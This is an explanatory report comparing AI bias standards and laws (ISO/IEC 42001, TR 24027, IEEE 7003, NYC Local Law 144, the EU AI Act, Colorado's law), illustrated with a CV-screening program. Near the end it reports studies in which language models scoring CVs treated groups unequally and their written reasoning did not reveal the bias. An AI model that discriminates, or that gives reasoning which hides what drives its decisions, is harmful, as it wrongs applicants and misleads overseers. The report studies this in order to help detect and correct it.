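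Internal audits have stricter rules. The organisation must define the criteria and scope of each audit, choose auditors who can be objective and impartial, and report the results to the relevant managers. A developer who monitors the CV program would be a poor choice to audit that monitoring. The organisation decides how often to hold audits after considering how important each process is and what earlier audits found.

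Clause 10.2 applies when something fails to meet a requirement, which the standard calls a nonconformity. Suppose the employer has set a limit of five percentage points on the difference in rejection rates and finds a difference of nine. It must correct the problem where it can and deal with the consequences, perhaps by having a recruiter reread the rejected CVs. It must also look for the cause, check whether its other AI systems could have the same fault and review whether the correction worked. This procedure is thorough and more specific than anything in TR 24027 about responding to a problem. But if the employer never set a limit, a difference of nine points breaks none of the employer's own rules, and Clause 10.2 doesn't require it to do anything.

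### What a certification auditor checks

To judge whether a management system meets ISO/IEC 42001, a certification auditor can ask to see the risk assessments, the statement of applicability, the monitoring results, the internal audit reports and the minutes of management reviews. The auditor can also interview staff to find out whether they follow the written procedures, and might trace one rejected applicant's complaint through the company to see who read it and what they did.

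Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025). It appeared in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, and adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Companies that obtained certificates before then did so when there was no published international standard for certifiers specific to AI.

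ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements on conflicts of interest and on auditors' technical knowledge and experience. BSI's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), the British edition, explains that certifiers need specific criteria for their staff because the market is new. A normative annex covers how long an audit should take, which matters because a certifier competing on price has a reason to send fewer people for fewer days. Other clauses cover sampling a company's sites, checking on it after certification, recertifying it, and suspending or withdrawing its certificate.

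These rules should make certificates more reliable, but ISO/IEC still define the activity as certifying a management system, not testing the client's AI.

Suppose the employer's only performance target is that the CV program must be at least 85% accurate across all applicants. As in the earlier example, the program is 90% accurate overall but only 72% accurate for carers. The employer has assessed the risk to carers, and a manager has accepted it. Staff measure overall accuracy every month, internal auditors confirm that they do, and top management reviews the figures twice a year. An external auditor could find all of this in order and recommend certification. Even if the employer had set a target for carers and the program missed it, the employer could keep its certificate by showing that it had noticed the problem and was dealing with it.

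This is not a defect in the audit, because no complex system always stays within its limits, and withdrawing certificates for every fault would encourage companies to hide faults.

### New York's compulsory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 takes almost the opposite approach. It requires employers to publish figures on how a hiring tool treats different groups, but it sets few requirements for how they manage the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that when the city began enforcing the law in July 2023, it was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. It therefore offers some of the best evidence on what happens when audits are required.

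The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) sets legal requirements on several points that the four documents leave open. An employer may not use a tool if its last bias audit was more than a year ago. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and keep it there for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

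For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's, as in the four-fifths rule. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but may leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data. The audit must also report how many people it excluded because their sex or race was unknown.

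For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss the differences that matter most. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 55 men and 45 women score above the median, so the impact ratio for women is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, women's chances of an interview are a quarter of men's, but the audited ratio would still be 0.82.

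The law does not require an audit to cover age, disability or caring responsibilities. It also sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

### Few employers published an audit

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look for the required documents from 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice telling applicants about the tool.

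This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves, and if two of them use the same CV program in slightly different ways, only one might need an audit. Outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report means that an employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

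Employers also have a reason to withhold poor results. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day adds up to $547,500 a year for one violation, and a discrimination lawsuit that used the published figures could cost far more. Published reports may therefore show better results than the typical tool produces. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule.

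### The audits themselves had gaps

In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. They found that 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 96%, because an audit can contain many ratios and a single low one is enough for it to count. Every low ratio came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

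In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Leaving those applicants out can distort the impact ratio. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.89, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If those 50 were all women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150 and the ratio would be 0.59. If the tool selected all 50 women, the ratio would be 1.33.

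Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave the necessary numbers, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. Both percentages show that a published ratio can be much less certain than it looks, though they don't measure how many tools treat groups unequally.

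Some audits had little connection with real hiring. One scored applicants with a random number function, which would give every group about the same result whatever the tool did. The rules also let vendors pool data from several employers, so readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. An employer that sets an unusually high pass mark could publish reassuring figures that mostly describe other companies.

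The yearly repeat audits, which should detect drift, also worked poorly. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, though some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools. Some new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, so they would have been unable to detect any change since. Several employers or auditors overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address, and reports often lacked a version number that would show whether the tool had changed. IEEE 7003 avoids part of this problem by having creators keep old versions of the bias profile, but it doesn't require them to publish any.

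### Enforcement was weak

The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city staff had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when they judged possible violations.

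The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Six months before the comptroller's report, the head of the enforcing department testified to the city council that it had not received many (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work. The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. DLA Piper reports that when the state's auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. Applicants also can't easily complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using.

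The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

### Do audits reduce bias?

Between them, the two studies of Local Law 144 and the comptroller's review, as DLA Piper describes it, cover whether employers published audits, what the audits contained and how the city enforced the law, but not whether audits made hiring fairer. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. To find out, researchers would need to know which employers use these tools and how applicants fared before and after the first audit.

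The evidence from New York is also of little use for judging certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which examines a company's processes and not its hiring figures. A useful study would follow certified and uncertified companies with similar AI systems and compare how the gaps between demographic groups changed.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including automated employment decision tools, affect employees.

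## Whether following these documents satisfies the law

A company can follow any of the four documents and still break the law on bias. None gives legal protection under the EU's AI Act, and SP 1270 disclaims any legal effect in the United States. The main exception is a 2024 Colorado law, which offered a limited defence to companies that followed ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Elsewhere the documents mainly help a company produce evidence that it looked for bias and dealt with what it found.

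### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act sets its strictest rules for high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) notes. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into use, rather than on the deployer, which uses it. An employer that builds and uses its own program for screening CVs is both provider and deployer.

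Article 10(2)(f) requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Article 10(2)(g) requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those biases, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page.

This is narrower than the ISO/IEC definition of bias, because it would not cover a program that sorts galaxies, but it does cover the CV program. EU equality law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify the rule. If most applicants with long career gaps are women, the provider has to examine the program's reward for unbroken service.

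Article 10 also covers the assumptions behind the data, including what the data are supposed to measure. A provider would have to consider whether "promoted by a manager" is a fair stand-in for "good at the job". The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the deployer will use the system. Article 10 specifies no fairness metric or tolerance, so providers face the same choices as under the four documents, but a regulator can reject what they choose. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a manager can accept the remaining risk to carers, but that acceptance would not make the provider's measures "appropriate" in law.

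Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A CV program that updates itself from each month's hiring decisions clearly falls under this rule. It is less clear that the program "continues to learn" if developers retrain it by hand once a year. Article 10, which specifically mentions outputs that influence future inputs, would still apply to the new training data.

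Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the list: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems for assessing creditworthiness or pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital that screens CVs would have to do this assessment, but an ordinary private employer with the same program would not. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that this is a minimum and that national authorities may scrutinise systems more rigorously.

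An assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 could supply much of the information Article 27 requires, such as who might suffer harm and how. Article 27 adds legal duties, including notifying the authorities of the results, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation keep its assessment private.

### When the duties start

These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses such as hiring and credit. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay partly to late standards and to member states being slow to set up supervisory authorities.

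If a provider puts a CV program on the market before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design later, the high-risk rules do not apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private employer could therefore use an old, biased program for years without breaching Article 10, although equality law would still apply.

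The same regulation lets deployers reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment in the fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 requires. This saves work, but a data protection assessment may include little about bias, such as which applicants lose out on job offers.

### Article 4a: using sensitive data to find bias

Testing for bias often requires information that data protection law restricts. EU law places tighter limits on "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age fall under the ordinary data protection rules, so an employer can compare men and women more easily than it can compare ethnic groups.

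The original AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias. Regulation 2026/1744 moved that permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. An employer that bought its CV program can now use such data to run its own tests for ethnic bias. Article 4a already applies, so that companies can prepare for the later deadlines.

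The conditions are strict:

- Other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be good enough for the purpose.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and no other party receives the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
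- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The European data protection authorities asked in January that the permission stay limited to what is strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported, and the final text uses those words.

Some of these conditions make the advice in the four documents harder to follow. TR 24027 suggests outside audits, but an employer that is not allowed to share the data might have to run the test itself and give the auditor only the results. The deletion rule also complicates repeated testing. The employer could keep the results and the reasons for each decision in IEEE 7003's bias profile, but it may need new data for the next year's test.

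Article 4a permits deployers to look for bias but does not require them to. It concerns only data protection, so it does not authorise an employer to treat applicants differently because of their ethnicity.

### How a standard gains legal force

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested to support an EU law. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write it, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. The Commission then decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

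Citation gives the standard legal effect. In its request for AI standards, the European Commission explains that a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". An authority that believes the system breaks the law would then have to rebut the presumption. Using the standard remains voluntary, but without the presumption, the provider has to show by other means that its approach is adequate.

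None of the four documents has been through this process for the AI Act. Neither NIST, a US agency, nor IEEE is one of the bodies that can write harmonised standards. ISO/IEC documents can be adopted as European standards, but adoption alone does not lead to citation.

CEN and CENELEC adopted TR 24027 in December 2023, but CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023) is still a technical report, so its advice remains optional in Europe. They adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European Standard in March 2026, which means their members must give it the status of a national standard. But the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) states that the standard "is not intended to be harmonised under the AI Act". Certification to "EN ISO/IEC 42001" therefore offers the same assurance as before the adoption, with no presumption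 of conformity with the Act.

The standard written for that purpose is EN 18286, on quality management. Its first full draft did not get enough votes from national members and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC. CEN and CENELEC published a revised version in the summer of 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, says the standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it.

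EN 18286 resembles ISO/IEC 42001, and the October 2025 draft on the page for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) has an annex matching the two. In the draft, "quality" means compliance with the AI Act's requirements for providers, while ISO/IEC 42001 measures success against the organisation's own objectives. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could reuse its procedures for training staff or controlling documents, but it would have to check them against the legal requirements.

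EN 18286 supports the Article 17 duty to have a quality management system. It does not establish whether a provider's data meets Article 10, so a provider that follows the standard fully is still not presumed to comply with that article's requirements on bias.

### The European bias standard

CEN and CENELEC are drafting a separate standard on bias, prEN 18283. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed it in July as under development. DIN now sells a draft dated November 2026. The standard has not been cited in the Official Journal, so following it gives no legal protection yet.

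EN 18286 went from its October 2025 draft to citation in about a year. At the same pace, the bias standard would be ready around November 2027, only weeks before the rules on hiring systems apply. A failed vote or a long dispute could easily make it late.

The draft defines concepts and measures, and sets requirements for assessing and treating bias. It covers bias in the data used to build or assess a system, and bias from algorithmic choices such as model design. This coverage is close to the technical part of TR 24027. The draft's published scope does not mention the institutional habits that SP 1270 emphasises, or recruiters who trust a score too much. A companion draft, prEN 18284, has metrics for dataset quality, including how representative the datasets are.

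The standard's scope may be too narrow. It covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", within the context of the AI Act. Suppose the employer's specification for the CV program includes a reward for unbroken service. The employer wants that bias, so on a literal reading it falls outside the standard. Article 10 has no such exception, because it applies to bias based on its likely effect on people, whatever the employer intended. The reference to the AI Act may be meant to close this gap. If it does not, the presumption of conformity would not extend to the reward, since a standard can create that presumption only for what it covers.

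The AI Act tells the Commission and the standards bodies to take international standards into account, and CEN and CENELEC have adopted several. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) gives two main reasons why adopting the ISO/IEC texts is not enough. International bodies have to find wording that countries with different ideas of fairness can accept, and the existing documents avoid the hardest questions about what bias is and how to correct it. The Commission has also warned against adopting ISO material uncritically where it may conflict with the purpose of the AI Act. Its request for standards mentions proxy discrimination and requires the standards to reflect EU fundamental rights. The JRC has similarly criticised international standards for protecting organisations' objectives more than individuals.

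Davis and Schmidt doubt that European committees will find the task easy. EU law gives the committees a common starting point, but a standard for every kind of AI could be too vague to help or too rigid to suit different uses. Davis and Schmidt also ask whether bodies with mainly technical expertise have the legitimacy to settle questions that legislators left open. One such question is how much worse a program may treat carers before it must be changed. If the standard sets a numerical limit, engineers will have made a political decision, but if it doesn't, a provider could choose a lenient limit and still claim the presumption of conformity.

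### Colorado's defence for companies that follow a framework

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, enacted in 2024, required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included both unjustified differential treatment and disparate impact. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme. Unlike the EU, Colorado named existing frameworks in the law itself, with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for the programme. Only the state attorney general could enforce the law.

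To use the defence, a company had to discover and correct the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to comply with the named frameworks or another framework at least as strict as the law. A certificate alone was therefore not enough. For example, an employer with a certificate could not have used the defence if it learned from a newspaper that its CV program unfairly rejected carers.

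SP 1270, TR 24027 and IEEE 7003 were not on the list. A company could have argued that IEEE 7003 was an equivalent framework, but would have had to prove it. The law also referred to the latest version of NIST's framework, so a federal revision that removed passages on harmful bias could have weakened a defence under state law without a vote in Colorado.

Colorado's law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025, after failing to agree on a rewrite, legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026 to allow more time for changes. That December, the president issued an order on state AI laws in which he criticised Colorado's by name, arguing that it could force AI models to produce false results to avoid differences between groups. He also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Legislators may have reworded the defence since 2024, so an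 employer should check the statute now in force before relying on it.

### Federal policy on disparate impact

Federal agencies have moved away from disparate impact since April 2025, when President Trump signed an order called *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. The order told them to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, on the grounds that it pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints. In December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The department's 2026 opinion against the four-fifths rule continued this policy.

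Disparate impact remains part of Title VII because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991, and a president cannot remove it by order. Private lawsuits also continue. In May 2025, a federal court in California allowed job applicants over 40 to bring a collective claim that screening software from Workday disadvantaged them. That case concerns age discrimination, which falls under a different statute, but it shows that AI hiring tools can create legal risk even when no federal agency acts.

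Federal agencies are now less likely to investigate an employer over an unexplained gap between groups, and more likely to object if the employer deliberately tries to close one.

### When correcting bias is itself discrimination

TR 24027 and IEEE 7003 allow developers to add bias to a system to counteract unwanted bias. Whether that is lawful depends largely on how the developers do it.

Suppose 100 suitable women and 100 suitable men apply for jobs. The CV program has a pass mark of 60, and it shortlists 80 of the women and 90 of the men. The employer considers two corrections:

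| Correction | Suitable women shortlisted | Suitable men shortlisted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 90 | 10 points |
| Lower the pass mark to 55 for women only | 90 | 90 | None |
| Stop rewarding unbroken service, for everyone | 87 | 89 | 2 points |

The lower pass mark for women is the better correction by the measure of equal opportunity. But a woman who scored 57 would make the shortlist and a man with the same score would not, purely because of his sex.

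In the United States, the 1991 amendments to Title VII prohibit employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a court treated the program's score as the result of such a test, the lower pass mark for women would be unlawful, even if the program underestimates women and a woman's 57 indicates the same ability as a man's 60. The prohibition has no exception for statistically sound adjustments.

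EU law allows limited positive action for an underrepresented sex. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider each man's individual circumstances. An automatic lower pass mark looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*, since nobody considers the individual circumstances of the man who scored 57. An unlawful correction also seems unlikely to count as an "appropriate" measure under Article 10 of the AI Act.

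Removing the reward for unbroken service leaves a gap of 2 points but applies one rule to everyone. It also deals with the cause, if long service is a poor predictor of how well people do the job. This is usually the safer correction in both places.

The timing of a correction for bias also matters. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few black candidates had scored well enough. The US Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The court added that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. By that reasoning, an employer has a stronger legal position if it changes the CV program before scoring real applicants than if it rescores them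 because it dislikes the result.

The law is less settled on methods that use sex or race only during training. After adversarial training, for example, the finished program scores each applicant without being given their sex. A man and a woman with identical CVs would get the same score, which makes a claim of different treatment harder to prove. A critic could still argue that the developers chose the program's rules because of their effect on each sex.

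IEEE 7003 requires creators to record such choices, and either side could use the record in court. An entry that reads "pass mark lowered by five points for women" would be strong evidence for the man who scored 57. The employer would be helped by an entry from before launch showing that unbroken service did not predict performance and that the team removed it for everyone.

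## Where the guidance gives instructions and where it only names a goal

A written record helps an employer in court only if the people who kept it knew what to write down. The four documents differ greatly in how much guidance they give on what to record.

Guidance is operational if two competent teams following it separately would produce comparable work, and an outsider could tell whether they had followed it. Their work is comparable if they answer the same questions in a form that lets a reader compare the answers, even if they reach different decisions about career gaps.

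Guidance can pass one test and fail the other. If a rule told recruiters to read every rejected CV twice, they would all do much the same thing, but nobody could check unless they kept a record. Anyone could check whether an employer had published a required statement on fairness, but two employers' statements might have nothing in common. "Use unbiased data" fails both tests. Even operational guidance can miss the problem. New York's impact ratio largely passes both tests but doesn't measure bias against carers.

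### Two teams build the same CV program

Suppose an employer asks two teams to build the CV program separately from the same personnel records, using one document at a time.

A team's main output under SP 1270 is a model specification. NIST writes that before release the specification "must" include the sources of bias the team identified, the techniques it used against them and the related test results. SP 1270 is only advice, so the team can skip this. The team also has to decide for itself which groups to study, how hard to look for bias and what limits to set.

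SP 1270 gives a similar hiring example, in which a program uses the length of time in previous jobs as a sign of suitability. This could disadvantage people who can't find reliable transport. One team might study how applicants get to work while the other studied career breaks, and both could write a full specification. An outsider could check that each specification had its three parts, but not that either team had found the most important sources of bias.

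ISO/IEC TR 24027 doesn't require the teams to produce anything. If they follow its advice on testing, each will have a list of groups, a metric and the reasons for choosing it, a tolerance, and a table of results. The formulas are exact, so two teams with the same groups, metric and test data would calculate the same figures. These results are easier to reproduce than those from any other part of the four documents.

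The choices that come before the calculation are much harder. In an example about shortlisting from CVs, ISO/IEC TR 24027 lists ethnicity, gender and age as features that can cause unwanted bias, and experience as a relevant feature. Elsewhere it warns that a program like the employer's could mark down carers as well as casual workers with many short contracts. The teams must therefore decide what counts as experience. An applicant might have worked for eight years, spent three years caring for a parent and been back at work for two. Without ignoring the report, one team could credit her with ten years' experience by counting all the years she worked, and another with only two by counting the years since her last break.

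ISO/IEC TR 24027 also lists ten open-source tools for examining models, along with several methods for working out which inputs matter most. It warns that these methods are not always suitable for detecting bias, and leaves the choice to the team.

Of the four documents, IEEE 7003 requires the most documentation about bias itself. Teams must set boundaries for what is acceptable, identify stakeholders, examine the data, list the risks, justify their metrics and plan the monitoring, and they must record the results in the bias profile. Consulting outsiders about risk is only recommended. The standard includes criteria for selecting validation data, which gives teams some help with testing, but they must decide unaided how much bias to accept and how to reduce it.

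An outsider who could read both bias profiles would soon notice a missing entry but would find it harder to compare the entries. If one team's boundary forbids rejecting anyone solely because of a career gap, and the other's limits the difference in rejection rates to five percentage points, the teams will run different tests, and the results won't show which program treats carers better.

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 include a risk assessment, a treatment plan, an impact assessment, a statement of applicability, and evidence from monitoring and audits. The employer can leave out reference controls if it gives reasons, and it can reject the guidance on bias after considering it. It must decide for itself whether fairness is an objective and how much risk to applicants is acceptable.

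ISO/IEC 42001 requires repeated risk assessments to give comparable results. This resembles the first test, but it applies only within one organisation. If the two teams worked for different employers, one could always rate the harm to carers as 4 out of 5 and the other always as 2, and an auditor could find that both had met the requirement.

The testing guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 42001 also gives organisations leeway when a system fails. An organisation can define acceptable reasons for a system to miss its target, such as poor image resolution in a vision system. The employer might include unusual CV layouts among these reasons. If carers often use such layouts to hide an employment gap, this would excuse many of the errors that harm them. When a system fails its criteria, the organisation should reconsider or manage the performance requirements, among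 other things. On one reading, this would allow the employer to lower the target.

| Decision | NIST SP 1270 | ISO/IEC TR 24027 | IEEE 7003 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of groups | Names groups that datasets often leave out | Suggests choosing groups before testing and checking combinations | Creators identify stakeholders and give reasons | The organisation decides |
| Sample size | No figure | A "statistically significant scale", with no figure | Creators decide as part of their evaluation | Methods must give "valid results", with no figure |
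| Choice of mitigation | Describes types of method and some legal risks | Lists methods without ranking them | Creators decide and record why | The organisation chooses controls and a manager approves the plan |
| Who is consulted | Affected people, before the decision to build (advice) | Affected groups, directly (advice) | Stakeholders help identify others; outside advice on risk is optional | Experts and users, "where necessary" (guidance) |
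| Frequency of checks | Continuous monitoring, with no interval for repeat assessments | After changes and during use, with no interval | Creators set a frequency and justify it | At "planned intervals", and for some changes |
| When to stop using the system | Retirement "may be necessary" | Suggests setting failure criteria | Creators decide, using the bias profile | Guidance on failed tests, with no duty to stop |

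TR 24027 gives the most concrete advice on stopping a system. It describes failure criteria as the lower bound of acceptable performance and warns that without them, a system can drift until unwanted bias arises unnoticed. For example, the employer could decide to suspend the CV program if, for two quarters in a row, it wrongly rejects suitable carers more than twice as often as other suitable applicants. The employer has to write this rule itself, but an outsider could then check it.

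### Should the wording be more exact?

Defenders of open wording point out that the same guidance has to suit very different systems. NIST says that what to measure "depends on the purpose, audience, and needs of the evaluations". Its SP 1270 compares the use of datasets to building codes, which apply general principles but take local geography into account. ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation adopt a definition of risk that suits its sector. IEEE's working group promotes IEEE 7003 as having "universal application", which would be hard to achieve with rules written for one industry.

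Exact numbers can also give a false impression of precision. A limit of three percentage points, for example, means little if only a few carers apply. ISO/IEC TS 12791 notes that measuring unwanted bias in data sources "is not usually tractable" but is easier with information on where the data came from. That supports asking for good records before asking for a number.

Critics reply that someone still has to make the value judgements. *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) examines this problem. Standards bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to decide what fairness requires, but if they write only what everyone already agrees on, they leave the hard questions to the companies that develop or use AI. The paper is about European standards, but the second outcome closely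 matches the CV case, where the employer decides what is fair to carers and an auditor may then certify that its paperwork is complete.

The comparison with building codes also supports the critics. A code can require a stronger roof where more snow falls and still specify how to calculate the load. Guidance on bias could likewise give exact instructions for adapting to local conditions.

Research on how practitioners use such guidance gives some support to both sides. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners because abstract principles are hard to put into practice. They found that a checklist could turn improvised work into a regular process and strengthen the position of employees who already cared about fairness. But its effect would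 depend on the organisation's culture, and people might misuse a checklist that did not meet practitioners' needs. The study did not measure whether the checklist made any system fairer.

NIST has not settled the question either. Its *Extended Outline* (2025) for a standard on documenting datasets and models asks reviewers whether the templates strike the right balance between detail and flexibility, and which parts should be required, recommended or informative.

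Laux and colleagues propose a compromise in which standards would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, and people with legitimate authority in each setting would make the value judgements. The precise requirements would then cover things an outsider can check. For the CV program, the employer might have to publish its rejection rates for carers and others, and a regulator or works council could decide whether the difference was acceptable. Publishing the figures achieves little, however, where nobody has the power to act on them.

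### When a language model scores the CVs

The metrics in TR 24027 and the requirements in TS 12791 are for classification and regression, but they can still apply to some uses of a language model. A language model that accepts or rejects each CV for the employer is classifying, and scoring each CV from 1 to 100 is close to regression. The employer can compare approval rates and errors across groups just as it would with an older program.

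In a test of this kind, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with the applicants' social identities assigned at random. The models gave higher scores to women, and lower scores to Black men, than to other candidates with similar qualifications. At a given pass mark, these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

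Artificial CVs largely solve the problem of small samples, because a tester can create thousands for any group. The tester can also vary the career gap and leave everything else unchanged. But the results show only how the model responds to what is on the page, and real carers' CVs may differ in ways the tester hasn't thought of.

Small differences in scores matter more when an employer interviews only the top few applicants. ISO/IEC TS 12791 warns that a fixed ranking can amplify small biases in a model's scores. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves with averages of 70 and 69, each with a standard deviation of 10. With a pass mark of 70, 50% of the first group and 46% of the second pass. With a pass mark of 86, about 5.5% of the first group and 4.5% of the second pass, so the second group's chance is almost a fifth lower.

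*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) showed that a model's bias can depend heavily on the wording of the task. In simple tests, telling a model not to discriminate had seemed to remove bias. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models could also infer demographics from clues such as the college a candidate attended, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

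The two studies agree about sex but partly disagree about race, so a result from one model and one set of instructions may not hold for another. Both also tested models that companies have since replaced. The employer would have to test the version it uses, with its own job advertisements and instructions, and test again whenever any of these changes. TS 12791 supports this approach by recommending that a company producing a pre-trained model anticipate many operating conditions, and that the organisation deploying it specify its own more precisely.

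Several steps in the four documents therefore still apply. The employer can follow SP 1270's advice to make tests resemble real use, and use IEEE 7003's bias profile to record the model version and the exact instructions. It can apply TR 24027's metrics to the decisions, and treat an update from the supplier as a significant change under ISO/IEC 42001. TR 24027 warns that a decision threshold set by hand can become invalid when the model is updated. This is a particular risk if the supplier changes the model without telling the employer.

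A recruiter who makes the final decision may not correct an AI program's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with recommendations that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The employer should therefore test the recruiter and the program together. SP 1270 gives good reasons to do this but no procedure for doing it.

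### References, conversations and agents

The metrics can't be applied directly to free text. If a language model writes references for departing staff, there is no approval or rejection to count. The employer could request references for identical work records under male and female names, and have readers rate the references without seeing the names. One team might ask readers how strongly each reference recommends the person, while another might count words about ability. Both methods are reasonable, but their results would not be comparable.

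Some of the earlier steps are still useful. The employer can identify the people a poor reference might harm and consult them. It can also use what ISO/IEC call exploratory testing, in which a varied group of trusted testers tries to provoke harmful outputs. This can reveal serious faults, but not how often they occur.

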